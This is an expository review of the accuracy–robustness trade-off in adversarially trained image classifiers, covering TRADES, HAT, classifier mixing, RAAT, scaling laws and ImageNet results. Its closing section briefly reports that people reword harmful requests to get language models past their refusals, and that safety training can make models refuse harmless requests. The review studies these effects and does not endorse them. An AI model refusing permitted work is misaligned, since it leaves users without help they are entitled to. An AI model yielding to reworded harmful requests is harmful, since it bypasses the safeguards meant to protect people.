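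With 3,072 features, this requirement is very weak, because a thousand times as many examples would raise the bound by only about 0.2%. When More and colleagues restrict the analysis to models with low robust error, the bound also depends on the perturbation budget. Neither version depends on the number of parameters, which would require further assumptions about the inputs, such as those of Bubeck and Sellke. The bounds therefore link robust generalisation to smoothness, but they do not yet show that a larger model would be more robust on new images.

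### Data and capacity on real images

Prach and Lampert tested whether too little data or too small a model limits image classifiers. They used networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so a large enough lead in the correct class's score proves that the answer is robust. The share of images with such a proof is the certified robust accuracy, a lower bound on robust accuracy. The l2 perturbation budget was 36/255, or about 0.14.

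Training data mattered more than network size. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five points of certified robust accuracy, with total computation held constant. More computation on a fixed training set helped much less. The networks were large enough for the available data, since they could fit the training images almost perfectly with proofs of robustness. A much larger training set might still require a larger network.

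Prach and Lampert looked for small but useful features, like the one in their theorem, by dividing the variation among CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 independent directions, ordered from largest to smallest. Removing the first 512 directions left only 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on what was left still had 85% clean accuracy, while a robust one had 9% certified accuracy. CIFAR-10 therefore contains faint patterns that ordinary networks can use but robust ones mostly cannot.

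These patterns are largely redundant, though. Using only the first 512 directions instead of the full images lowered clean accuracy from 94% to 91% and certified accuracy from 62% to 61%. Training for robustness lowered clean accuracy much more. Prach and Lampert trained one architecture with two settings of the same loss function. One setting gave 93.2% clean accuracy and no certified robustness, and the other gave 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. No setting they tried did well on both measures.

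## How training methods set the balance

Many training methods, like the one Prach and Lampert used, have a setting that trades clean accuracy for robustness. Plotting clean against robust accuracy for each value of the setting gives a curve. A new method may just reach another point on a known curve. To improve on the curve, it has to raise one accuracy without lowering the other, on the same data, with the same network and against a strong attack.

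### TRADES and its weight

TRADES, one of the methods that Yang and colleagues compared, has an explicit weight for robustness. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, derive it by splitting the robust error in two. If an adversary can make a classifier wrong on some input, then either the classifier was already wrong on the unperturbed input, or it was right and an allowed perturbation changes its answer. In the latter case, the decision boundary lies within ε of the input. No input falls into both groups, so

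robust error = clean error + boundary error,

where the boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within ε of its boundary. The boundary error is therefore the gap between clean and robust accuracy, which does not by itself imply a trade-off, since both errors on the right could be zero.

Clean error and boundary error cannot both be small in the following example. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches at every step of length ε. The Bayes classifier has no clean error, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of a switch. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% clean error and no boundary error, so its robust error is 50%. As in the earlier example with the numbers 1 to 4, the conflict arises because perturbations can change the correct label.

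Gradient descent can't minimise a count of errors, so TRADES uses smooth losses that are at least as large. For two classes, let the sign of a score f(x) be the predicted class, and let φ be a decreasing loss with φ(0) ≥ 1. If the boundary lies within ε of x, some allowed x′ has a score of zero or of the opposite sign. Then f(x)f(x′) ≤ 0, and φ(f(x)f(x′)) is at least 1. Averaging the largest such value over all inputs therefore gives an upper bound on the boundary error. With more than two classes, the training program minimises

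E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′)) ],

where f(x) is now the network's output for all classes. L(f(x), y) is the ordinary loss on the clean input. The part multiplied by β is a stability term, which measures how far the adversary can move the output away from the output on the clean input. It does not contain the label y, so the program can also compute it for unlabelled images. Adversarial training has no such weight, because it compares only the attacked output with the label.

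In the example with switching labels, a very small β gives the Bayes classifier and a very large one gives the constant classifier. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of β on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, at an l-infinity budget of 0.031. The table gives their accuracies against a 20-step gradient attack and the two errors calculated from them, all in per cent.

| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean error | Boundary error |
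|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 8.69 | 64.78 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 12.99 | 42.33 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 16.18 | 34.15 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 18.28 | 31.08 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 adds about four points of accuracy under attack for each point of clean accuracy lost, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds less than half a point for each point lost. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point and raised accuracy under attack by 4.6 points.

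With TRADES, a larger network reached 88.64% clean accuracy and 49.14% accuracy under attack at β = 1, and 84.92% and 56.61% at β = 6. Zhang and colleagues list adversarial training at 87.30% and 47.04%. TRADES with β = 1 scores higher on both measures, which would be an improvement in the trade-off itself. But these figures depend on gradient attacks, which can fail on networks trained with a low β and so overstate their robustness.

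### Robustness that a stronger attack removes

In *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) trained networks with β = 3 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Two runs differed only in their random seed.

| Run | Clean | 10-step gradient attack | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
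| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The unstable network does better on both measures under the gradient attack, but AutoAttack shows that it is only about half as robust as the regular one. Most of the difference comes from Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that does not use gradients. The unstable network's loss surface is so rugged that gradients no longer lead to the harmful perturbations that still exist. Li and colleagues trace this to the stability term. Training reduces the change in output that its own gradient attack can find, which it can do by making the attack fail.

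They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy was at least eight points higher under the gradient attack than under Square Attack. With β = 1, all ten runs were unstable at every batch size and learning rate they tried. With β = 3, the number of unstable runs ranged from zero to ten, and with β = 6 it was never more than one. Instability was less common on CIFAR-10, so the original result for β = 1 may be sound, but gradient attacks alone can't establish that. AutoAttack is therefore the fairer test for the methods below.

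### Balls that contain another class

TRADES and adversarial training both push a network to make the same prediction for every allowed perturbation of a training image. If the perturbed versions belong to more than one class, that prediction is wrong for some of them.

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no choice of budget avoids this problem. Suppose ε* is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes an image's correct label. A network trained with a budget below ε* may still fail on larger perturbations that don't change the label, such as a slight change of brightness across the picture. A network that is robust beyond ε* gives the wrong answer when the label changes. A better distance measure would solve this if it always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. But copying the label of the nearest known example would then classify every image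 correctly, so constructing such a measure is as hard as the classification task.

In one study, 40 people labelled handwritten digits, some of which the researchers had altered. At an l-infinity budget of 0.3, an automated method changed the label that people gave to 21 of 100 digits. On digits whose label had changed for people, an ordinary network gave the new label 33% of the time and an adversarially trained one never did. The sample is small, but across training budgets, networks trained with larger budgets matched people's labels less often. Even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than the ordinary one.

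All the networks had 99% clean accuracy, so that measure does not reveal this failure. Tramèr and colleagues attribute it to overly robust features, which predict the label in the dataset but are not what people use to recognize digits. The number of bright pixels, for instance, helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even under perturbations of 0.4. A network that relies on such features can score well on both clean and robust accuracy and still ignore a real change from one digit to another. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem but did not remove it.

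Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that perturbations of the usual size, 8/255, change the label people give to only a few per cent of images, so label changes probably explain little of the clean accuracy that robust networks lose on this dataset.

### A target that removes the conflict by definition

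Even if the most probable label stays the same throughout the ball, its probability may change. Suppose a blurred digit is a "3" with probability 0.9 and a slightly more blurred copy is a "3" with probability 0.6. The usual robust loss compares the model's output on the copy with the original's probability of 0.9. A model that gives the true probabilities for both images therefore has a positive robust loss, and a model that minimises this loss generally gives the wrong probabilities.

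*Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* introduces a loss called the self-consistent robust error (SCORE), which compares the model's predictions with the true label probabilities at the perturbed input rather than at the original one. Under this loss, the same model is optimal for both accuracy and robustness.

Nobody knows the true probabilities for photographs, so the researchers relate SCORE to the usual robust loss. Let R be the usual loss, S the SCORE loss, and C the average over inputs of the largest distance between the true probabilities at x and at any allowed x′. If both losses measure a distance between probabilities, the triangle inequality gives

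|R − C| ≤ S ≤ R + C.

While R is large, lowering it also lowers the upper limit on S. But once R falls below C, S must be at least C − R, so further training makes the model smoother than the data. In a one-dimensional example where C was about 0.12, S began to rise when R reached that value.

The commonly used loss, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is not a distance. It can be replaced with the squared difference between probabilities, for which a similar bound holds. This change, together with a cap on the loss, was tested with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using AutoAttack at 8/255 and averaging five runs. Adversarial training improved from 82.46% clean and 48.39% robust accuracy to 82.80% and 49.63%. TRADES improved from 81.47% and 49.14% to 83.75% and 49.57%. Both accuracies rose with the same network and data, so these are small shifts of the trade-off curve.

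The curve was also flatter with a larger network and a million generated training images. Lowering the weight β from 6 to 2 raised clean accuracy from 86.64% to 89.28% and lowered robust accuracy only from 60.78% to 60.13%. At β = 4, both accuracies were higher than at β = 6.

The gains come from the new training loss. The new definition does not change measured robust accuracy, because the researchers assume for testing that the correct label is constant within each ball. Any trade-off on the benchmark therefore remains, and they acknowledge that limited data can still cause one.

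Where a perturbation changes the correct label, the redefinition resolves the conflict mostly in name. In the example with switching labels, the Bayes classifier's robust error falls from 100% to zero, although an attack can still change its answer for every input. The new definition is reasonable if the perturbation really turns the input into a member of another class, but it does not help someone who needs the label of the original object, such as a road sign that an attacker has altered.

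### Removing unneeded margin

A network can also be more robust than the perturbation budget ε requires. If its boundary is already more than ε away from a training image, moving it further doesn't improve robust accuracy on that image, but may cause the network to misclassify clean images of a neighbouring class. Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022), in *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, found that adversarial training increases the margin unnecessarily in certain adversarial directions. Their method, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds training examples that lie further out in these directions and are deliberately labelled as another class, which pulls the boundary back toward the original image.

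Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report that HAT notably improves clean accuracy with no loss of robustness. A later comparison in *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) is less favourable. On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, it lists HAT at 59.19% clean and 23.75% robust accuracy. TRADES, which HAT modifies, has 55.39% and 24.51%, and ordinary adversarial training has 56.56% and 25.02%. HAT therefore gains 3.8 points of clean accuracy over TRADES and loses 0.8 points under AutoAttack. That is a good exchange, but the figures come from different experiments and a lower β in TRADES might have produced something similar, so they don't show that HAT shifts the trade-off curve.

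### Mixing two classifiers

Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, combine a standard network with a robust one instead of training a single network to do both jobs. For each class,

mixed probability = (p_standard + γ · p_robust) / (1 + γ).

The model is the standard network when γ = 0 and approaches the robust network as γ grows, so users can change the balance between accuracy and robustness without retraining.

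Mixing can do better than a simple compromise because the robust network tends to be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. In the worst case, an attack makes the standard network give a wrong class a probability of 1. The mixture is still correct if the robust network gives the right class a lead of more than 1/γ over every other class, which is 0.67 for γ = 1.5. On a clean image, the robust network might give a wrong class a lead of only 0.3, while the standard network gives the right class a lead of nearly 1. The mixture then picks the right class, because the standard network's lead is larger than 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. A suitable γ thus keeps the robust network's confident answers under attack and corrects many of its uncertain mistakes on clean images.

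This argument works only for probabilities, which can't exceed 1. Raw scores have no fixed limit, so an attack could raise the standard network's scores enough to overcome any lead the robust network has. In experiments, *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) also found that mixing probabilities works better than mixing raw scores.

Bai and colleagues then add a third network that detects signs of an attack and sets γ separately for each image. Attackers have fooled such detectors before, so the researchers trained and tested theirs against attacks on the whole system. On CIFAR-100, the full system reached 85.21% clean accuracy and 38.72% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its clean accuracy was ten points higher than that of any model then on RobustBench, and only one of those models was more robust. *MixedNUTS* (2024) skips the extra training and transforms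 the robust network's outputs so that its confidence separates right from wrong answers more clearly. It reached 83.08% clean accuracy and 41.80% robust accuracy, about two points lower and three points higher than the earlier system.

These results are well beyond what single robust networks had achieved, but the mixture uses more resources. Its standard network can learn from much larger image collections, which have helped robust training less, and the whole mixture has more than 500 million parameters. It is still one function from images to labels, so any limit set by the data distribution applies to it too. The earlier curve on CIFAR-100 was therefore not such a limit, because the mixture exceeded it.

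### Robust Alignment

*Robust Alignment* (April 2026) starts from training images close to the decision boundary. A common explanation for the loss of clean accuracy, also given in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training* (2024), is that requiring a constant prediction around every image makes the boundary too complicated, particularly near such images. To address this, some researchers gave these images more weight in training, while others gave them less weight or perturbed them less.

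Wang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. They defined a boundary sample as a correctly classified training image that the network misclassifies under an attack with a tenth of the budget, 0.8/255. Reducing the perturbations of these images to 0.8/255, or to zero, had almost no effect on the final network's robustness, and the small perturbation gave better clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbations of the other images seriously reduced robustness. Training with full perturbations of boundary samples therefore seems to lower clean accuracy without improving robustness.

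Wang and colleagues explain this as a misalignment between the input and the network's internal representation of it. Conventional training forces the network to represent visibly different versions of an image in the same way. Under their definition of robust alignment, moving part of the way from an image to its attacked version should move the representation at every layer by the same fraction, as long as the predicted label stays the same. The training program does not enforce this directly. Their method, robust alignment adversarial training (RAAT), approximates it as follows:

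1. Attack each training image with a tenth of the budget. If the network then gets it wrong, train on this weakly perturbed version. Otherwise, train on a version perturbed with the full budget.
2. Make two copies of the image with different random crops and flips, and attack both with the full budget.
3. Blend the two attacked copies in a random proportion. Penalise any difference between the network's prediction for the blend and the same blend of its predictions for the two unattacked copies.

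The penalty applies only to images that the network already classifies correctly. Its theoretical support is limited. One theorem concerns vanishingly small budgets. Another shows, in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues, that additional unlabelled inputs can close the gap between clean and robust error, but RAAT uses altered copies of the images it already has.

The main experiments use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255 and three runs per method. Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack, in per cent. Cons-AT is an earlier method that penalises differences between the predictions for two attacked copies of an image. WRN-28-10 is a larger network than ResNet-18.

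| Images and network | Adversarial training | TRADES | Cons-AT | RAAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92 / 46.74 | 79.67 / 47.62 | 83.42 / 47.72 | 83.69 / 47.94 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56 / 25.02 | 55.39 / 24.51 | 58.53 / 25.39 | 58.53 / 25.65 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 46.32 / 17.07 | 46.75 / 16.60 | 46.54 / 17.60 | 46.77 / 17.88 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 87.49 / 50.96 | 85.35 / 51.88 | 86.90 / 50.83 | 87.54 / 51.76 |
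| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 59.95 / 27.27 | 59.51 / 27.71 | 60.84 / 27.74 | 59.89 / 27.81 |
| Tiny ImageNet, WRN-28-10 | 47.79 / 20.00 | 51.14 / 20.02 | 50.12 / 20.64 | 49.32 / 21.30 |

RAAT is more robust than adversarial training in every row, by 0.5 to 1.3 points, and its clean accuracy is higher or practically the same, so the improvement is small but real. Its advantage over Cons-AT is less clear. With the smaller network, the advantage is never more than 0.3 points on either measure, about as much as results vary between runs. With the larger network on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, RAAT is more robust than Cons-AT but has lower clean accuracy.

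RAAT++, a variant of RAAT with a different loss, mostly trades clean accuracy for robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with the larger network, its robust accuracy is 0.3 points higher than RAAT's and its clean accuracy is 4.7 points lower.

Wang and colleagues also rank RAAT against nine published methods on CIFAR-100 by the mean of clean and robust accuracy, and RAAT comes first with 42.09. The mean is a poor measure of a trade-off, because a network with 85% clean accuracy and no robustness would score higher, at 42.5. Elsewhere they use the harmonic mean, which is low if either accuracy is low. By that measure RAAT scores 35.7, slightly below the 36.0 of ADR, a 2024 method that trains on softened labels. PIAT, a 2025 method that averages the network's parameters between training epochs, is less accurate than RAAT on clean images but more robust, with 56.04% clean and 26.09% robust accuracy.

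A fairer test adds RAAT to the code of an earlier method, ReBAT, using another small network. On CIFAR-10, ReBAT alone has 82.09% clean and 50.72% robust accuracy, and the combination has 82.76% and 51.65%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy rises from 56.13% to 56.92% and robust accuracy from 27.60% to 28.08%. The combination also beats RPAT, a 2025 method that encourages predictions to change smoothly with the perturbation, by about 0.5 to 1 percentage point on each measure. So better training on the same images shifts the curve, but by far less than the extra unlabelled images of Carmon and colleagues did.

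## What trained classical models show

Larger networks and many more training images have raised clean and robust accuracy much more than new training methods alone have. In 2018, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, and the best network of 2025 had 95.76% and 74.97%.

### How attacks measure robustness

Published robust accuracies are only upper bounds, and a weak attack can make a network look much more robust than it is. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists a CIFAR-10 network with 86.36% clean accuracy that scores 60.44% under a one-step gradient attack but 48.10% under AutoAttack.

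The four attacks in AutoAttack fail for different reasons. Two follow the gradients of different losses and adjust their own step sizes. A third looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. Because RobustBench tests every entry with AutoAttack, its figures are often lower than those originally reported. The larger TRADES network described earlier scored 56.61% under its designers' gradient attack but 53.08% on the leaderboard.

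Some defences fail almost completely. One network on RobustBench has 93.79% clean accuracy and 0.26% robust accuracy, and another has 91.03% and 0.00%. If such networks had been tested only against weaker attacks, they would have looked like proof that robustness requires very little loss of accuracy.

AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. One defence adds a step to a trained network that flattens small variations in its internal features. With this step, the leading network of 2024 scored 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack that replaced the step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's 73.71%. Another network also scored lower with the step under this kind of attack (68.94%) than it did without the step (71.07%). The step seems to have hindered AutoAttack without making the networks more robust.

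### CIFAR-10 since 2018

The table shows how the results have changed at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. The 2025 figures come from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, by Wu, Song and colleagues, and the rest come from RobustBench. A WideResNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, and the numbers in its name give its depth and width. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts the image into patches and combines them with attention.

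| Year | Network | Parameters, millions | Images added to the training set | Clean, % | Robust, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | None | 94.78 | 0.00 |
| 2018 | WideResNet-34-10 | 46 | None | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 | 500,000 real | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | None | 85.29 | 57.14 |
| 2020 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 500,000 real | 91.10 | 65.87 |
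| 2021 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 100 million generated | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 | 50 million generated | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 | 300 million generated | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| 2025 | ViT-L/2 | 302 | 50 million generated | 95.76 | 74.97 |

The 2025 network is more accurate on clean images than the ordinary WideResNet in the top row, but it is eight times as large and was trained on far more images. It is still about 4 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary networks, which are now close to 100%. In 2018, when the best ordinary networks reached about 98.5%, the gap was about 11 points. Robust accuracy is still more than 20 points below clean accuracy.

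Most of the recent progress depends on generated images. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, learns from the CIFAR-10 training set and then produces millions of new pictures of each class. Their quality matters as much as their number. Between 2021 and 2023, better generators raised both the clean and the robust accuracy of the same WideResNet by about 4.5 points, even though it trained on half as many generated images.

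Wu and colleagues adversarially trained a vision transformer with 85 million parameters. With only the original images, it reached 77.16% accuracy on clean images and 56.85% under a 40-step gradient attack. When nine out of ten training images were generated, these figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. The generators were trained on only the 50,000 original images, so the originals must have contained more useful information than direct adversarial training could extract. Much of the apparent trade-off in this case therefore came from the training method.

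The extra data also weaken the trade-off. Raising the TRADES weight β from 2 to 6 lowered the transformer's clean accuracy from 95.21% to 93.07% and its robust accuracy from 71.22% to 70.69%. Robust accuracy peaked at 71.31% with β = 3, so only the step from 2 to 3 exchanged clean accuracy for robustness, losing 0.86 points of clean accuracy and gaining 0.09 points of robust accuracy. Longer training and a larger transformer then raised both. On CIFAR-100, the same approach gave 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy, compared with 75.22% and 42.67% for the best earlier WideResNet.

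### A scaling law and its ceiling

To test how much further this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters. They used seven sets of generated images of different quality, with 5 to 100 million images per run. They showed each network nearly every image only once, to measure the value of additional images rather than of repetition. The study covered more than 230 combinations of network and training set.

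They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α, β and E are fitted constants. This β is an exponent, unrelated to the TRADES weight. A larger network reduces the first term and more images reduce the second, but neither affects E, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and images. B and E depend on image quality, which the researchers measured by how closely the statistics of generated images match those of real ones. E is 0.56 for one of the best available generators, and the formula predicts that it would be 0.48 for a perfect one.

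The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and number of images. With perfect images, the optimal network size grows as the 0.48 power of the computation and the optimal number of images as the 0.52 power, so a hundred times more computation should go into a network about 9 times larger and about 11 times as many images. By this standard, the record network of 2023, with 267 million parameters, was too large. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 93.11% clean and 71.59% robust accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 0.9 points higher than the record network's, and its clean accuracy was 0.14 points lower.

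Converting the loss to accuracy gives a maximum robust accuracy of about 90%. Even matching human performance, which the paper also estimates at near 90%, would require about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as the paper's best network used. By the paper's estimate, this would take 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024 about 3,000 years.

The human test described earlier suggests that the ceiling may exist because some attacked images no longer show their labelled class. The three people's accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower on the attacked images than on the originals. When the researchers removed the 727 images that failed their test, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people rose from 90.46% to 96.46%.

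The close match between the two estimates of 90% is weaker evidence than it looks. The attacks targeted the network rather than people, and the human estimate assumes that people would correctly classify every image the network got right. The fitted ceiling is extrapolated over many orders of magnitude and applies to WideResNets trained with a single TRADES weight. The fitted loss also combines clean and adversarial errors, so the fit does not show how much clean accuracy a network at the ceiling would have. It also does not show whether a different training method could exceed the ceiling.

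Changing the type of network has already helped. The transformer of Wu and colleagues exceeded the best WideResNet by 2.08 points in clean accuracy and 1.26 points in robust accuracy, while using fewer parameters and fewer generated images of lower quality. This shows that the fitted constants do not depend on CIFAR-10 alone, though the result is still consistent with a ceiling of 90%, which is 15 points away. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) still cites the 90% plateau. In April 2026, the top entry on RobustBench was the 2024 WideResNet because the transformer was not listed.

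### ImageNet

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) gave early evidence of a trade-off on ImageNet. It compared 18 well-known networks, none of them trained to be robust, by measuring how large a perturbation was needed to fool each one. Smaller perturbations were generally enough to fool the more accurate networks, and the size needed fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the clean error. A network's design affected its robustness more than its size did.

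This correlation is among ordinary networks, all of which fail at the perturbation budgets that benchmarks use today. The most accurate of them is slightly more fragile than the least accurate. The correlation is often cited as evidence that robustness reduces accuracy, but we can infer little from it about the best combination of the two that robust training could reach.

Adversarially trained networks are better evidence about the trade-off. The figures below are for AutoAttack at an l-infinity budget of 4/255. Swin-B is a transformer that applies attention within small windows of the image.

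| Year | Network | Parameters, millions | Clean, % | Robust, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | ResNet-50 | 26 | 76.52 | 0.00 |
| 2019 | ResNet-50 | 26 | 62.56 | 29.22 |
| 2022 | ViT-B | 86 | 69.10 | 34.62 |
| 2022 | Swin-B | 88 | 75.05 | 47.42 |
| 2024 | ViT-g | about 1,000 | 83.9 | 71.0 |

The two ResNet-50 rows show a loss of 14 points for the same architecture. The ViT-B result comes from *When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022), where changes to the training procedure raised clean accuracy by 6.8 points and robust accuracy by 5.8. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) gives the Swin-B figures and also compares ordinary and adversarial training on three sizes of another transformer, XCiT. With ordinary training, the XCiT networks had clean accuracies between 80.36% and 82.65%, and the researchers estimate that adversarial training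 lowered them by about 10 points.

Wang, Li and colleagues trained the network in the last row on more than a billion captioned pictures from the web (*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, 2024). To keep the computation manageable, they trained first on small pictures with a one-step attack, then briefly on larger pictures with a three-step attack. The network's robust accuracy was 11.4 points above the previous record. Its clean accuracy is higher than that of the ordinary XCiT networks, though the best ordinary ImageNet networks had reached about 91% by 2022.

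Scale did not remove the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy for a given network. For a smaller transformer, using a three-step attack instead of a one-step attack in the final stage of training raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 50.6% to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy from 75.0% to 73.0%.

*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. CLIP can classify a picture by choosing the class name that fits it best, without being trained on the classes. On ImageNet, the robust version has 74.8% clean accuracy and 60.0% robust accuracy, while OpenAI's original model has 76.6% and 0%. The 1.8-point difference in clean accuracy probably understates the trade-off, because the robust model is larger and learned from more than twice as many pictures, and an ordinary model with the same advantages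 would probably score higher.

The robust model also has a weakness that ImageNet accuracy does not reveal. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs chosen because they are hard for networks to classify, the robust model scores 46.1% and the original 77.5%. On the drawings and sketches in ImageNet-Sketch, the robust model does better, with 68.3% against 61.0%. Robust training may make a model rely more on shapes that remain visible in a sketch and less on the details needed to classify unusual photographs, although the models' different training data could also explain part of this pattern.

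Making an existing model robust reduces accuracy more. A short period of robust training can preserve accuracy on the images it uses while reducing it on others. In the same comparison, a version of CLIP that had received adversarial training only on ImageNet had 74.9% clean accuracy on that dataset, close to the 75.5% it had before. On ImageNet-A, its accuracy fell from 70.8% to 19.8%.

### When adversarial examples improve clean accuracy

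Adversarial examples can also raise clean accuracy. *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2019) introduced AdvProp, which trains a network on both clean and attacked images. Many networks use batch normalisation, which rescales internal values according to their mean and variance in the current batch of images. These statistics differ between clean and attacked images, so a shared set fits neither well. AdvProp keeps a separate set for each and uses only the clean set at test time.

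Adding attacked images to training raised EfficientNet-B7's accuracy on clean ImageNet images by 0.7 points, and a larger version reached 85.5%, a record for training without outside images. The gains were larger on degraded images. The attacked images seem to act as data augmentation, teaching the parts of the network shared by clean and attacked images features that ordinary training neglects.

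Clean accuracy can improve without separate statistics. *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training* (2022) gave a vision transformer one learned input token for clean images and another for attacked images, and shared everything else. This raised clean accuracy on ImageNet by 1.12 points, to 83.76%. Replacing the clean token with the attacked one makes the same network more robust but less accurate on clean images, so the trade-off returns when the network has to withstand an attack. Blending the two tokens gives results in between.

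Training on weak attacks can improve clean accuracy without any separation. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained networks with an attack budget of 0.5/255, an eighth of the usual ImageNet budget. Clean accuracy rose for transformers and for MLP-Mixers, which mix image patches without attention, but fell for convolutional networks.

None of these results refutes a trade-off at a fixed level of robustness. Such a trade-off means that the best clean accuracy among classifiers with, say, at least 60% robust accuracy is lower than the best among all classifiers. AdvProp improves a network that has no robustness requirement to meet. It shows that ordinary training had not reached the best possible clean accuracy, which raises the clean accuracy that a robust network has to match.

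### The dimension of a learned class

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, March 2026) connects a network's robustness with the shape of the region that the network assigns to each class. The paper defines this region as all possible inputs to which the network gives that class more than 90% probability. For "cat", the region includes pictures of cats, but it can also include inputs that look like noise to a person.

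They sampled each region by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network was 90% confident. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples filled. One measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal axes:

(sum of the λ)² / (sum of the λ²).

The ratio is 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, and close to 1 if a single direction dominates. A second measure, based on the distances between neighbouring samples, served as a check and gives a lower bound at these sample sizes.

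For an ordinary WideResNet on CIFAR-10, the region for each class had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real pictures of a class. A region that extends in nearly every direction is likely to pass close to any given picture, so a small perturbation is enough to move the picture into it. In a simplified model with ellipsoidal regions, the expected squared l2 distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as the dimension rises from a few to 3,072.

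Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, with robust accuracies from 0% to more than 70%. They plotted a clear negative correlation between dimension and robust accuracy but didn't give a coefficient. The most robust networks had ratios of about 250, still far above the ratio for real pictures. Random samples from these networks' most compact regions sometimes looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, while samples from most other regions looked like noise. Robust ImageNet networks followed the same trend. An ordinary ResNet-50 filled more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions.

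The correlation does not establish that low dimension causes robustness, since adversarial training could produce both. The 90% threshold may also exaggerate the difference. Ordinary networks often assign test images probabilities above 95%, but robust ones usually assign correctly classified images only 60% to 70%. A robust network's samples therefore come from a part of the class where its confidence is unusually high, and this part may be smaller and simpler than the region that determines its answers.

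The ordinary WideResNet has 94.78% clean accuracy, and the most robust network in the study has 93.68%, so a network can evidently lose most of these extra dimensions and only a little clean accuracy. It is less clear whether it could go down to 10 dimensions, because the participation ratio gives little weight to directions with small variance, and Prach and Lampert found that such directions carry a good deal of information about the label.

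### Language models

Robustness means something different for a language model that should refuse dangerous requests. An image benchmark allows only small numerical changes to the input and assumes that the label stays the same. A person who wants a harmful answer can reword the whole request, and no simple measure of distance separates the rewordings that keep its meaning from those that change it. A harmless question may also differ from a harmful one by only a few words.

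Training a model to refuse harmful requests can damage its other abilities, which researchers measure with ordinary tests of reasoning or knowledge. It can also lead the model to refuse harmless requests. *Safety Tax* (2025) reports that training reasoning models to refuse harmful requests lowered their accuracy on reasoning problems. The study measured refusals rather than resistance to determined attackers, so it shows an effect of safety training in general, not of robustness in particular.

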